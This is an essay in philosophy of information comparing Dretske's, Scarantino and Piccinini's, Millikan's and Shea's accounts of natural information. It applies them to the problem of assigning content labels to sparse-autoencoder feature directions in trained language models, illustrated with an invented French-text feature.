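# Probabilistic Theories of Natural Information and the Content of Feature Directions in Trained Models

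## Natural information, Dretske's demand for certainty, and feature directions

Natural information is what one event or state indicates about another because of a relation between them in the world that doesn't depend on convention. Smoke carries natural information about a fire, footprints in the snow about someone who walked by, and spots on a patient's skin about measles. The event or state that carries the information is called the signal. Philosophers took up the notion because these relations seem to hold whether or not anybody notices them, which makes them promising for explaining how brains, and possibly other physical systems, come to have states that are about something.

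The most influential theory of natural information comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. His 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* holds that a signal carries information about something only if it makes that thing certain. Most everyday signals don't meet this condition. Ruth Millikan, Nicholas Shea, Brian Skyrms, and Andrea Scarantino with Gualtiero Piccinini have since proposed weaker, probabilistic conditions, but they disagree about which are right. A practical version of this disagreement arises in machine learning. Researchers who examine trained language models find internal directions of activity that seem to track properties of the input, and label these directions with terms such as "French text". Such a label attributes content to a state of the network, so researchers need a reason to name one property rather than the others that occur with it.

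### Spots and bus bells

The word "natural" goes back to a distinction drawn by the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) compared the remark that certain spots mean measles with the remark that three rings on a bus bell mean the bus is full. One cannot sensibly say that the spots meant measles but the patient did not have measles, whereas one can say that the rings meant the bus was full but the conductor was mistaken. Someone also meant something by the rings, or at least should have, while nobody means anything by the spots.

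Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural. He preferred this distinction to the older one between natural and conventional signs because some gestures have nonnatural meaning without being conventional, and a government's budget can mean a hard year ahead without being a sign of one. Any meaning that a state inside a trained network has is natural, like that of the spots. Engineers choose the training procedure and the data, but they do not assign a meaning to each internal direction, so any content it has must come from how it relates to other things.

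### Certainty, and the case against it

Dretske's condition uses conditional probability. P(B|A), "the probability of B given A", is the probability that B holds in cases where A holds. If a doorbell rings a hundred times and a visitor is there on 95 of those occasions, the probability of a visitor given a ring is 0.95. In a summary of the book, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the definition as follows. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

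P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some. The probability given k alone must be less than 1, which excludes anything that was already certain. Background knowledge can also change what a signal carries. For example, news that an opponent's knight is not on one square carries the information that it is on another if the player knows that the remaining squares it could have reached are occupied. Finally, the link between the signal and the fact must be lawful, so a thermometer in one room carries no information about a second room that just happens to be at the same temperature.

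Dretske has three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, a lower threshold would allow a signal to carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could give each of two facts a probability of 0.91 while the probability of both together was as low as 0.82. Second, Dretske accepts what he calls the xerox principle, which says that if a signal carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then the signal also carries the information that A. With a threshold below 1, small losses at each link in a chain can add up until the last signal falls below the threshold, even though every link met it. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that this person has the information that it is.

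Critics replied that almost nothing meets the standard. In *Probability and information* (1983), the philosopher Patrick Suppes noted that a Geiger counter in any real experiment misses some particles and sometimes clicks when none is present. He argued that it would be absurd to conclude that the experiment conveyed no information. He was also unpersuaded by the arguments about conjunction and copying, because people do trust a conclusion less when it rests on many separate premises, and they do expect a message to become less accurate as it passes from person to person.

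Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, make the same objection with everyday examples. Mumps occasionally produces spots, smoke machines produce smoke, and children ring doorbells and run away. Dretske partly answered this objection by treating stable background facts, such as sound doorbell wiring, as "channel conditions" that one may take for granted. But Scarantino observes in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015) that children who ring and run are common and are not part of the channel. He calls this difficulty the Stringency Problem. He also notes that Dretske later dropped the demand for a law and asked only that something explain why the correlation persists, but still required the correlation to be perfect.

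This objection seems right when applied to a theory of the signals that animals and instruments actually rely on, but it doesn't answer the bag of balls example. Anyone who drops the demand for certainty has to accept that a receiver can have information about a condition without being in a position to know that it holds.

Even Dretske's demand for certainty would not give a signal just one content. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is a parallelogram, and that it is not a circle. Dretske accepts this because he takes the information in a signal to be nested, unlike the linguistic meaning of a sentence.

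### Coincidence and probability raising

Once the demand for certainty is dropped, one could say that a signal carries information about whatever it correlates with. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* distinguishes two relations that the word "correlation" covers. One is the degree of coincidence, which is how often B occurs when A does. The other is probability raising, which means that B is more probable given A than without it.

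How often B accompanies A does not determine whether A raises the probability of B. If B accompanies A 20 percent of the time and never occurs otherwise, then P(B|A) = 0.2 and P(B|not A) = 0, so A raises the probability of B. If B also occurs 20 percent of the time without A, the degree of coincidence is the same, but both conditional probabilities are 0.2, and learning that A has occurred does not help anyone predict B. It doesn't help with a much stronger coincidence either, if B occurs 70 percent of the time both with and without A. A signal can also raise the probability of B a great deal, say from 5 to 45 percent, and a creature that predicted B every time it received the signal would still be wrong more often than right.

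Some authors compare P(B|A) with P(B|not A), others with the plain probability of B before anyone takes A into account. The plain probability is called the prior, and P(B|A) the posterior. On whether A raises the probability of B the two comparisons always agree, because the prior is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A).

If one of them lies above the average, the other lies below it. The comparisons can differ on how large the rise is.

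Rats are sensitive to the difference between coincidence and probability raising. In the second experiment of *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* (1968), the psychologist Robert Rescorla divided eighty rats into ten groups and gave each rat twelve two-minute tones a day for five days, along with brief electric shocks. The groups differed in how probable a shock was in a two-minute interval with the tone and in one without it. He then sounded the tone without shocks while the rats pressed a bar for food, and measured how much their pressing slowed, since a frightened rat presses less.

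The rats showed little or no fear of the tone when a shock was equally probable with and without it. This was true when both probabilities were 0.2, the numbers Stegmann uses, and even when both were 0.4. Rats did learn to fear the tone when the probability of a shock was 0.2 during the tone and zero otherwise. A group with a probability of only 0.1 during the tone and zero otherwise also learned to fear it. That group feared the tone considerably more than the group with a probability of 0.4 in both conditions, which had received far more shocks during the tone. Twenty years later, Rescorla reported in *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988) that researchers had repeatedly found the same pattern with other conditioning procedures.

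What a rat learns about a tone depends on more than whether the tone raises the probability of shock. If a light already predicts the shock, and the experimenter then presents light and tone together before each shock, the rat learns little about the tone. The tone raises the probability of shock overall, but it adds nothing for an animal that has seen the light, much as a signal adds nothing in Dretske's definition when k already makes the fact certain. Stegmann takes such experiments to show that probability raising matters to animals, because it lets them make predictions they otherwise could not. The experiments do not establish that scientists mean probability raising when they write "information", and he finds several uses in research on animal behaviour where they do not.

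### Directions inside a network

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, the network represents a token by a long list of numbers, called its activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature direction is a direction in that space, and researchers interpret how far a token's activations extend along it as the strength of one feature on that token.

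The idea behind this is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d,

where h(x) is the activation on input x, each w is a feature direction, and each ρ(x) is the value of some property of the input, such as whether it is in French. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, a condition known as superposition. Some of the directions must then overlap, and a reading taken along one of them also picks up any overlapping feature that happens to be present. This interference gives one more reason to expect that activity along a direction will seldom make any property of the text certain.

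In a toy model the researcher can look the directions up. In a trained language model nobody knows them beforehand. One approach is to pick a property in advance and train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of parts, in two steps:

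z = σ(Uh + b), then ĥ = Dz + c.

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of coefficients z, most of them zero on any given token, and the decoder adds up the corresponding columns of the matrix D to produce an approximation ĥ. The function σ typically sets low values to zero. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to reduce the gap between h and ĥ while holding down the number or size of the nonzero coefficients. Each column of D is a direction in the original space. A feature counts as active when the coefficient for its column exceeds a threshold, and that activity is the signal whose content is in question.

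These columns are only candidate feature directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, whether or not those parts match properties a person would recognise, such as being in French or about law. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct well and still split one feature of the network across several columns. Some dictionaries (the usual name for the set of columns) have tens of millions of entries, but Shi and colleagues caution that these totals are not counts of features.

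Labeling a column in words is a further step. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat a description of a feature as a hypothesis, and count a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. Testing the feature on similar inputs that lack the described property gives stronger support. For a supposed French feature, these inputs might include Spanish news reports and English contracts.

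### Three properties and one feature

An invented example makes the problem of content concrete. Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 tokens, on 10,000 of which a certain feature is active.

| Property of the token | Tokens with the property | Of these, tokens where the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| French legal text | 1,000 | 900 |
| French text of any kind | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Non-English text of any kind | 200,000 | 9,900 |

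The probabilities in this example are frequencies, or shares of the tokens in the corpus. All French legal text is French, and all French text is non-English, so the 8,000 French tokens on which the feature is active include the 900 legal ones. The feature is also active on 100 English tokens.

Under Dretske's condition, the feature carries information about none of the three, since none is certain when the feature is active. If raising the probability is enough, it carries information about all of them. Yet a researcher could make a case for any one label, because the feature misses few French legal tokens, most of its activity falls on French text, and hardly any falls on English.

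An answer is determinate if it picks out one condition, or a narrow set of conditions, from rivals that would otherwise fit equally well. This demand is closely related to what philosophers of mind call the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains the problem with the concept of a cat. Small dogs sometimes trigger the concept too, so a theory that ties content to causes has to explain why the concept means cat and not cat-or-dog. Stegmann raises a similar worry about vervet monkeys. Their eagle alarm calls increase the probability of an approaching eagle, but also of an approaching feathered animal, an approaching object with two eyes, and other monkeys running into the bushes.

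Content is trivial when the rule that assigns it is so permissive that nearly every state carries information about nearly every condition. If a rule assigned the feature only the three properties in the table, we would not know whether to call it a French feature or a non-English one, but we would still learn something about it. The content would be trivial if the rule also assigned the feature every property of text that is even slightly more common among those 10,000 tokens than elsewhere, and did the same for every other direction in the network. "Carries information about French" would then be true of the feature and of a great many directions that nobody would call French.

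## Scarantino and Piccinini: information that does not require truth

A signal that doesn't make a condition certain will sometimes occur without it. For example, a child may ring the doorbell and run away, leaving nobody at the door. Grice would have denied that this ring meant a visitor, since he took natural meaning to require truth. But Scarantino and Piccinini hold that even this ring carries natural information about a visitor, because visitors are more probable when the bell rings than when it doesn't.

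### The Probability Raising Thesis

They call their condition the Probability Raising Thesis for Natural Information. Take a signal s that may be in state F, and an object o that may be in state G. If s's being F carries natural information about o's being G, then the following must hold:

P(o is G | s is F) > P(o is G | s is not F).

The inequality compares two probabilities, and neither depends on whether o is in fact G. Both stay the same even if a particular bell rings when no one is there. Information also comes in degrees on this view, so the more a signal raises the probability of G, the more information it carries about G.

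Scarantino and Piccinini distinguish information *that* o is G from information *about* o being G. Information *that* o is G is all-or-nothing, and a signal can carry it only if o is G. Information *about* o being G is graded, and a signal can carry it whether or not o is G. Someone who hears the child's ring can therefore have information about a visitor who isn't there, which may seem odd if the two phrases are confused. An ordinary doorbell never carries the information that a visitor is at the door. It carries the information that a visitor is probably there, which is why people answer the door. Dretske made the same distinction in 1981, but he built his theory on the all-or-nothing kind because he wanted to explain knowledge. Scarantino and Piccinini accept that information can yield knowledge but deny that it must do so every time.

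Scarantino and Piccinini argue for the graded kind of information because it explains behaviour. Animals rely on correlations that sometimes fail. For example, they run from a sound that predators make, but sometimes something harmless has made it. Scarantino and Piccinini explain some of these mistakes by saying that the animal received probabilistic information about an event that did not occur. If only true signals carried information, information could explain the same flight from the same sound only when a predator had made it.

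Stegmann's account of how such an explanation would work is less favourable to Scarantino and Piccinini. In the past, a sound raised the probability of a predator, so animals learned to run from it, or their species evolved to do so. Now, when an animal with that disposition hears the sound, it runs. Probability raising appears only in the first step, where it relates kinds of event over many occasions. Stegmann concludes that the explanation does not require individual signals to be the primary carriers of information. The argument from behaviour shows that imperfect correlations matter to animals, but it doesn't settle whether a single false alarm carries information itself or only belongs to a kind that usually does.

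The thesis is also incomplete as written. Its "if ... then" form makes probability raising a necessary condition for carrying information, but in the next sentence Scarantino and Piccinini treat it as sufficient, saying that a signal can carry information simply by raising a probability. If it is sufficient, a signal carries information about every condition it makes more probable, whereas a necessary condition would only exclude candidates for the signal's content.

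The second gap is that the inequality has no term for reliability, although Scarantino and Piccinini write that signals carry information about whatever they "reliably correlate" with. Stegmann finds two senses of the word in their work. Suppose footprints of a certain shape raise the probability of quail by 94 percent in one forest, but by only 54 percent in another, where pheasants leave identical prints. The footprints in the first forest are reliable in one sense, because the correlation there is strong, but unreliable in another, because it weakens elsewhere. A predator that moved to the second forest would hunt less successfully. Scarantino and Piccinini explain reliability in the second sense, in which a correlation must hold across a range of future and counterfactual circumstances. That would be an additional condition, and they do not say how wide the range must be.

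### The Probabilistic Difference Maker Theory

Scarantino revised the account in 2015 and named the result the Probabilistic Difference Maker Theory. He borrows from Bayesian confirmation theory, which uses probability to study how evidence bears on hypotheses, and treats the signal as evidence and the condition as the hypothesis. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had noticed in 1950 that "this evidence confirms the hypothesis" can mean either that the hypothesis is now highly probable or that it is more probable than before. Dretske's definition required both a rise in probability and a final probability of 1, but Scarantino separates the two.

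Given background data d, a signal r carries *incremental* information about s being F exactly when it changes the probability of that condition:

P(s is F | r, d) ≠ P(s is F | d).

The *overall support* that the signal gives is just the posterior, P(s is F | r, d).

The sign in the definition is "not equal", so a signal that lowers a probability carries information too, which Scarantino calls negative. The 2010 paper had mentioned this possibility in a footnote and set it aside. To measure the amount, he uses the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior:

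log₂ [ P(s is F | r, d) / P(s is F | d) ].

This is the log-ratio measure. It is positive when the probability rises, zero when it stays the same and negative when it falls. Each doubling of the probability adds 1.

Background data make information a relation among a signal, a condition and a set of propositions that somebody may or may not know. An explanation of a particular animal's behavior uses the data available to that animal. With different background data, a signal that would raise the probability of a condition can even lower it, as Scarantino illustrates with an example from the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. If we then see a black crow, it becomes *less* probable that all crows are black,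 because such a sighting is about ten times more likely in the second world.

Scarantino accepts that, because of this relativity, the Difference Maker Theory does not meet two of Dretske's aims, which were to show that information exists in the world independently of any possible interpreter and to reduce knowledge to it. He maintains that the information is still objective, as a car's velocity is objective relative to an observer, because nobody's opinion changes the amount once the data are fixed. This defence depends on the probabilities themselves being objective, which raises separate questions about which cases to take them over.

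Scarantino then defines the whole content of a signal as two figures for each of the source's n possible states: how much the signal supports or countersupports the state, and how probable the state is given the signal. Both figures are needed, because a state with a posterior of 0.8 may have been just as probable before the signal, and the change in probability alone, which is what Skyrms lists, doesn't determine whether the state is now likely.

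Dretske's example of a four-state source illustrates such a content. Each state starts with a probability of 0.25. The signal raises the second state to 0.8, supporting it by about 1.7. It lowers the first and third to 0.07 and the fourth to 0.06, countersupporting them by between 1.8 and 2.1. The content is this profile over all four states, and a short label such as "probably the second state" summarizes it.

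### Accidental correlations

Shea and Millikan both require a correlation to hold for some reason, such as a causal link, before it can carry information. Scarantino drops this requirement, using an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose every coin now in Goodman's pocket happens to be silver. For someone whose background data include this fact, the news that a certain coin is in the pocket carries the information that it is silver. This is so even though being in the pocket does not make a coin silver, and the pocket may hold copper coins tomorrow. Scarantino thinks that those who require a reason have confused what information is with when one can rely on it.

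The example is weaker than it looks, because the background data already include the generalisation about the pocket. It shows only that a receiver who knows of an accidental correlation can use it. A receiver who had seen only a few of the coins would need a reason to expect the next one to match.

Stegmann traces the disagreement to an ambiguity in the claim that correlations mean animals "can" infer one thing from another. If the claim is about how animals acquire the ability, accidental correlations are enough, because animals learn from a correlation whether or not it has an underlying cause. Rats will avoid a food after X-rays have made them ill, although the food did not cause the illness. If the claim is that the animal's inference is justified, there should be some reason for the correlation to continue. Scarantino concedes in a footnote that the requirement may have to return in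 a theory of representation, because only reliable information is likely to produce representations.

A training corpus can contain many accidents of this kind. If most of its French documents happened to come from one website, a feature active mainly on French text would also raise the probability of that site's page layout. Under Scarantino's definition, the feature would carry information about both the language and the layout, even if the two had no deeper connection.

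### A signal without its usual partner

Any theory that allows imperfect correlations must cover cases where a signal occurs without its usual correlate. Stegmann calls such an occurrence "wild" and compares how three accounts treat it.

For Shea, information belongs first to kinds of event. Rings of the bell, as a kind, carry the information that a visitor is there, and the child's ring is one of them. Stegmann points out that if individual signals inherit information from their kind, the child's ring carries the false information that a visitor is there. He reports that the philosopher Kraemer considers this a major problem for Shea, because philosophers widely assume that natural information cannot be false. Allowing false natural information would also remove a standard way of distinguishing it from representation, since only representations are supposed to be capable of error.

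Scarantino has a related objection to Shea's wording. If a signal raises the probability of a condition from 0.01 to 0.02, Shea's definition implies that the signal carries the information *that* the condition obtains, which sounds like conclusive support for something very probably absent. It is safer to say that the signal carries information *about* the condition.

Millikan avoids false information by holding that a signal carries information only when it is connected in the usual way to what it signals. On her account, black clouds are not a sign of rain unless it rains. She requires truth but not certainty, since she allows imperfect correlations. Cases like mumps and smoke machines, which are evidence against requiring a probability of 1, therefore do not by themselves refute her.

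Stegmann objects that wild and normal signals belong to the same imperfectly correlated kind. If only the normal ones carry information, something other than the correlation must account for the difference. A receiver that cannot tell them apart will also respond to both in the same way, which is hard to explain if the wild ones carry no information.

Scarantino and Piccinini never address wild signals as a separate problem, but Stegmann assembles an answer from what they say. The child's ring carries the information that a visitor is more likely to be there, which is true even though nobody is. Natural information can therefore be about something that is not the case without being false. This answer seems the best of the three because it meets Kraemer's objection and treats indistinguishable rings alike. It also means that natural information alone cannot account for error. Scarantino and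 Piccinini accept that nonnatural information can be false, as when a distracted driver rings the bus bell three times on an almost empty bus, but nonnatural information already presupposes meaning.

Scarantino also argues directly against Millikan, with an invented example about fever. A patient has a probability of 0.1 of having each of three diseases. Given a fever, the probabilities are as follows:

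- measles, 0.99
- flu, 0.1001
- dengue, 0.0001

The probabilities add up to more than 1, so a patient may have more than one of the diseases. Suppose the patient turns out to have dengue. As Scarantino reads Millikan, a sign needs only a non-accidental pattern and the truth of what it signifies. On that reading, this patient's fever is a sign of dengue, even though fever makes dengue a thousand times less probable. Millikan could exclude this case by also requiring a positive correlation.

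The flu case would remain. If the patient has flu and not measles, the fever is a sign of flu and not of measles, although it barely changed the probability of flu and would lead anyone who saw it to expect measles. Nobody could have learned from the fever that the patient had flu. Scarantino makes the same point about a conditioned rat. If a bell is almost always followed by a shock but once in a thousand trials by sugar pellets, the rat also freezes when the pellets are coming.

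These cases are persuasive if the information in a signal is what a receiver can learn from it, but less so if the question is what produced this particular signal. A doctor who asks what a patient's fever is a sign of may want to know its actual cause. If the cause was flu, "flu" is then the right answer even if measles was more likely. The dengue case also depends on Scarantino's paraphrase of Millikan, since her requirement that sign and signified connect in the usual way might already rule the case out.

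Other philosophers defend the truth requirement because of what they want to use information for. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin replaced probabilities with a counterfactual. They say smoke carries information about a fire only if there would have been no smoke without the fire, which requires an actual fire. Enomoto (榎本, 2022) reviews this debate in *自然的情報は間違い可能性をもたないのか？* ("Is natural information incapable of error?") and describes a test devised by D'Alfonso. The test has eight principles, including truth, that a flow of information should obey if it is to support knowledge. Dretske's theory satisfies all eight if the receiver's background knowledge is left out of the definition, and the counterfactual theory satisfies five. Probability raising satisfies one, the principle that if A carries information about B, then the absence of B carries information about the absence of A.

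An ordinary die shows how completely two of the other principles can fail. Suppose the signal is that the roll was 1 or 2.

- The signal raises the probability of "2 or 3" from 1/3 to 1/2. Learning that the roll was 2 or 3 would raise the probability of "3 or 4" by the same amount. But the signal rules out "3 or 4" entirely, so information does not pass along the chain.
- The signal also raises the probability of "1 or 3" from 1/3 to 1/2. The only roll that satisfies both "2 or 3" and "1 or 3" is 3, which the signal excludes. It carries positive information about each condition and negative information about their conjunction.

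Dretske worried that with thresholds, small losses might add up, but with probability raising, the support can disappear in a single step. A feature can therefore carry positive information about French text and about legal text without carrying positive information about French legal text, so a researcher has to measure the combination separately.

Enomoto does not think this refutes the probabilistic theories. He argues that imperfect correlations are hard to combine with guaranteed truth, because a receiver usually cannot tell whether a signal has succeeded on a given occasion, so it is consistent to give up the truth requirement. He concludes that the two camps use one name for different phenomena, and that there is no single answer to whether natural information can be false. That seems right about much of the dispute. Scarantino and Piccinini keep the truth requirement for information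 *that* something is so, and disagree with Dretske mainly about which kind of information cognitive science needs.

### Graded information in the French-text feature

Under the Probability Raising Thesis, the feature in the invented corpus carries information about all three candidate labels, but in very different amounts. French legal text has a probability of 0.09 when the feature is active and about 0.0001 when it isn't. For French text of any kind the figures are 0.8 and 0.012, and for non-English text 0.99 and 0.19. The feature carries this information on all 10,000 tokens where it is active, including the 100 English ones. Its activity on the English tokens is not an error under the thesis, because French is more probable when the feature is active.

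The Difference Maker Theory gives a fuller description. Scarantino's definition applies to a source that is in one state at a time, so the overlapping labels have to be divided into separate groups. With no background data beyond the corpus frequencies, the content is this:

| State of the token | Prior probability | Probability when the feature is active | Log-ratio measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| French legal text | 0.001 | 0.09 | +6.5 |
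| Other French text | 0.019 | 0.71 | +5.2 |
| Other non-English text | 0.18 | 0.19 | +0.1 |
| English text | 0.8 | 0.01 | −6.3 |

The profile does help with one of the labels. Non-English text other than French is scarcely more common among the active tokens than in the corpus as a whole, so the rise in non-English text is almost entirely a rise in French, which the 0.99 alone does not show. But the theory has no rule for turning the profile into a label. French legal text has the largest increase and other French text has the highest final probability, and Scarantino's definition includes both figures without ranking them.

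The profile also depends on the list of states and the background data, neither of which the feature determines. Someone could divide the same tokens by subject, by date or by whether they contain accented letters, and each division would give a different correct content. If the background data already include that a token is French, the feature carries no incremental information that it is French or that it is not English. It still carries some about legal text, whose probability rises from 0.05 to about 0.11.

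Real features raise the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", and considers whether it might instead be a feature for bridges or famous landmarks. If the feature is active mainly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, its activation raises the probability of all three, so the thesis does not determine which of them is the feature's content.

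Scarantino regards natural information as a starting point for explaining what a state represents, not as a complete account, and some work on language models uses it in that way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) first requires that a state and the property it represents share a nonzero amount of mutual information, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. The system must also be able to exploit that information, and exploiting it must contribute to the system's robust behaviour.

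*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representing something required carrying information in Dretske's sense, a language model could never misrepresent, and that a notion of information without the truth requirement might allow a closer link between information and representation. Scarantino and Piccinini's notion removes only part of this obstacle to misrepresentation. It lets a feature carry information about French on an English token, but that information is a true claim about probabilities. For the feature to be wrong about the token, its content would have to be that the token *is* French, and raising the probability of French does not give it that content.

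## Shea: correlations that explain how a system succeeds

Nicholas Shea's theory explains how a state can misrepresent by looking at what the state does for the system that contains it. His notion of information is at least as permissive as Scarantino and Piccinini's, so a single state carries information about many conditions. He holds that the correlations that explain how the system succeeds at its tasks determine what the state represents. A state misrepresents when it occurs without the condition it represents.

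### Three definitions of correlational information

Shea published a first version of the theory in 2007 under the name infotel-semantics. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, quotes its definition of information. A signal R carries the correlational information that a condition C obtains if and only if, for a common natural reason within some domain in space and time,

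chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur).

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, replaces this with a wider notion and a narrower one. The wider notion is plain correlational information. An item a being in state F carries it about an item b being in state G exactly when

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb).

Here Fa means that a is in state F, and Gb means that b is in state G. The definition no longer mentions a common reason, and a signal that lowers a probability now counts as well. The new definition also compares the posterior with the prior, not with the probability when the signal is absent. Shea says in his replies to reviewers of the book that using the prior spares psychologists who study animal learning from counting the occasions on which a stimulus did *not* occur, which they find hard.

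The narrower notion, exploitable correlational information, brings the reason back. There must be domains D and D′, which Shea calls regions, such that if a is in D and b is in D′, then either

P(Gb | Fa) > P(Gb) for a univocal reason, or

P(Gb | Fa) < P(Gb) for a univocal reason.

A univocal reason is a single explanation for the correlation throughout the domain. Shea illustrates it with an imaginary shade of green, green-123. On meat, the shade is a sign of a bacterium that makes people ill. On leaves, it is a sign of a toxin that plants produce to deter animals. Someone who falls ill after eating green-123 meat may start avoiding all food of that colour, including leaves. They are right about the leaves only by luck, because the bacterium has nothing to do with the toxin. The colour carries exploitable information about poison among meats, and also among leaves, but not across the two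 together.

This condition excludes the coins in Goodman's pocket, at least if nothing explains why they are all silver. It may exclude less in a training corpus, since a domain can be any collection of cases. A single fact about how someone gathered the documents could explain why French correlates with one website's page layout. The correlation would then be exploitable within the corpus, even if it failed everywhere else.

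Shea calls his definition of exploitable information "extremely liberal". It sets no minimum strength, and a correlation may be strong in one domain but weak in a larger one that includes it. How strong a correlation must be depends on the case, and even a very weak sign of a predator can be worth acting on because being eaten is so harmful. The psychologist Randy Gallistel suggested that Shea use mutual information instead. Shea replies that mutual information belongs to a whole set of signals and a whole set of conditions, so it doesn't determine which condition any one signal is about. His work with Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao lists how much a signal changes the probability of each condition, but such a list doesn't reduce the number of conditions the signal could be about. He therefore relies on other facts about the system to narrow them down.

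### Artiga's objections to the 2007 theory

The 2007 theory relied on evolution for this. It is a form of teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content by biological function. In the standard version, a state represents the condition that explains why the behaviour it prompted succeeded in the past. For example, a scrubwren's trill call represents danger because fleeing at the sound helped other scrubwrens only when there was danger.

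Shea worried that if a state's content is defined as the condition under which acting on it succeeds, then the common explanation that an animal succeeds because its state is true becomes circular. It would be like saying that a pill makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He therefore required the state to also carry correlational information about the condition, since this relation can be defined without mentioning success.

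Artiga doubts that such a weak relation can make the explanation informative. The low-frequency calls of fin whales correlate with the breeding season, the presence of a male, seasonal migration and the absence of sea ice. He grants that the evolutionary part of the theory would exclude most of these as candidate contents, but he questions whether the informational part explains anything about success. When a male *Photinus* firefly sees a flash, its brain state raises the probability that a willing female is present, but also the probability that a predatory firefly is imitating the females' signal. False signals carry the same information as true ones, so information alone can't explain why one attempt succeeded and another failed.

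This last point is correct, but it is a weaker objection to the 2018 theory. In that theory, the correlation helps explain how the system came to behave as it does, and success on a particular occasion depends on whether the represented condition holds.

Artiga also objects that the 2007 theory leaves some new signals without content. A honeybee's dance indicates the direction and distance of nectar, and a bee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before. If there is no nectar at the location it indicates, this dance has never coincided with the condition it seems to represent.

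Shea's book addresses this problem with a further definition, in which a whole range of states carries information about a range of conditions. Someone who has seen a few tree trunks can learn that the number of rings equals the tree's age in years. They can then date a tree with forty-two rings, even if they have never seen that number before, because the same process of growth links every ring count to an age. Similarly, a new dance belongs to a system that already relates dances to places. One false dance does not remove this relation, because Shea bases the probabilities on lawful regularities rather than on a tally of past cases.

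### Task functions and a machine that recharges itself

In the 2018 theory, success means producing an outcome that is both robust and stabilised, which Shea calls a *task function*. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. It is stabilised if producing it in the past directly helped to preserve the system's tendency to produce it. This can happen through natural selection, learning from feedback or, in an organism, staying alive. When a macaque picks up a grape, both the arm movement and getting the grape help to preserve the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly. A designer's intention can also give a system a task function, but Shea sets this case aside because intentions already have content.

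His main illustration is an imaginary machine that moves along a line and has to recharge at a power source. It has four internal components:

- r correlates with the machine's position.
- t correlates with the position of the power source.
- δ, which equals t − r, correlates with the distance to the power source.
- a, which depends on δ, correlates with the machine's velocity.

At first t varies at random, so the machine goes to different places. When it happens to reach the power source, recharging fixes t at its current value. From then on the machine returns to the source from any starting point, and it does so because reaching the source recharged it in the past. Reaching the source is therefore a task function.

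Suppose the source is at position 10. If the machine is at 4, δ is 6 and the machine moves forward. If it is at 13, δ is −3 and it moves back. Suppose a fault then makes r read 3 too high. The machine stops at 7, because r reads 10 there, and it fails to recharge. On Shea's theory, it fails because r represents its position as 10 when it is at 7.

Without a history, the same machine would have no task functions, and its states would have no content. Rupert (2021), in a symposium paper on *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that Shea ties content too closely to success. Cognitive scientists also use representations to explain behaviour that neither succeeds nor fails. For example, people asked to name furniture are more likely to write "lamp" if they have been shown the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it. Shea could reply that a state gets its content from successful behaviour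 and keeps it in other cases. Rupert thinks this reply may be unavailable, because Shea counts two states as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way.

### Unmediated explanations

Each component of the machine also correlates with conditions it does not represent. If a lamp shines from one end of the line, r correlates with the brightness of the light at the machine's position. This correlation can explain how the machine reaches its power source, but only if we add that brightness varies with position. Shea says such a correlation plays a *mediated* role in the explanation. The correlation between r and position plays an *unmediated* role, because no further correlation is needed to connect it to the task.

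On Shea's theory, a component of a system represents a condition if it carries unmediated explanatory (UE) information about that condition. UE information is exploitable correlational information that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The explanation must also show how the system's components carry out an algorithm for the task.

Philosophers have often tested such theories on the frog, which catches flies with its tongue. Certain cells in its retina fire when a little black thing moves nearby. If we explain the frog's survival by the cells' correlation with little black things, we have to add that most of those things are nutritious. The correlation with flying food explains it without that addition, so on Shea's theory the cells represent flying food. The theory has this result even though a frog can't tell a fly from other little black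 things, and even if the cells correlate more closely with a pattern of light on the retina.

A stronger correlation therefore does not always determine what a system represents. Shea makes a similar point about a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, nearly all of them inside pitcher plants. The frog finds these pools by the sight and smell of the plants, but spawning succeeds in any suitable pool, so the frog represents water and not pitcher plants.

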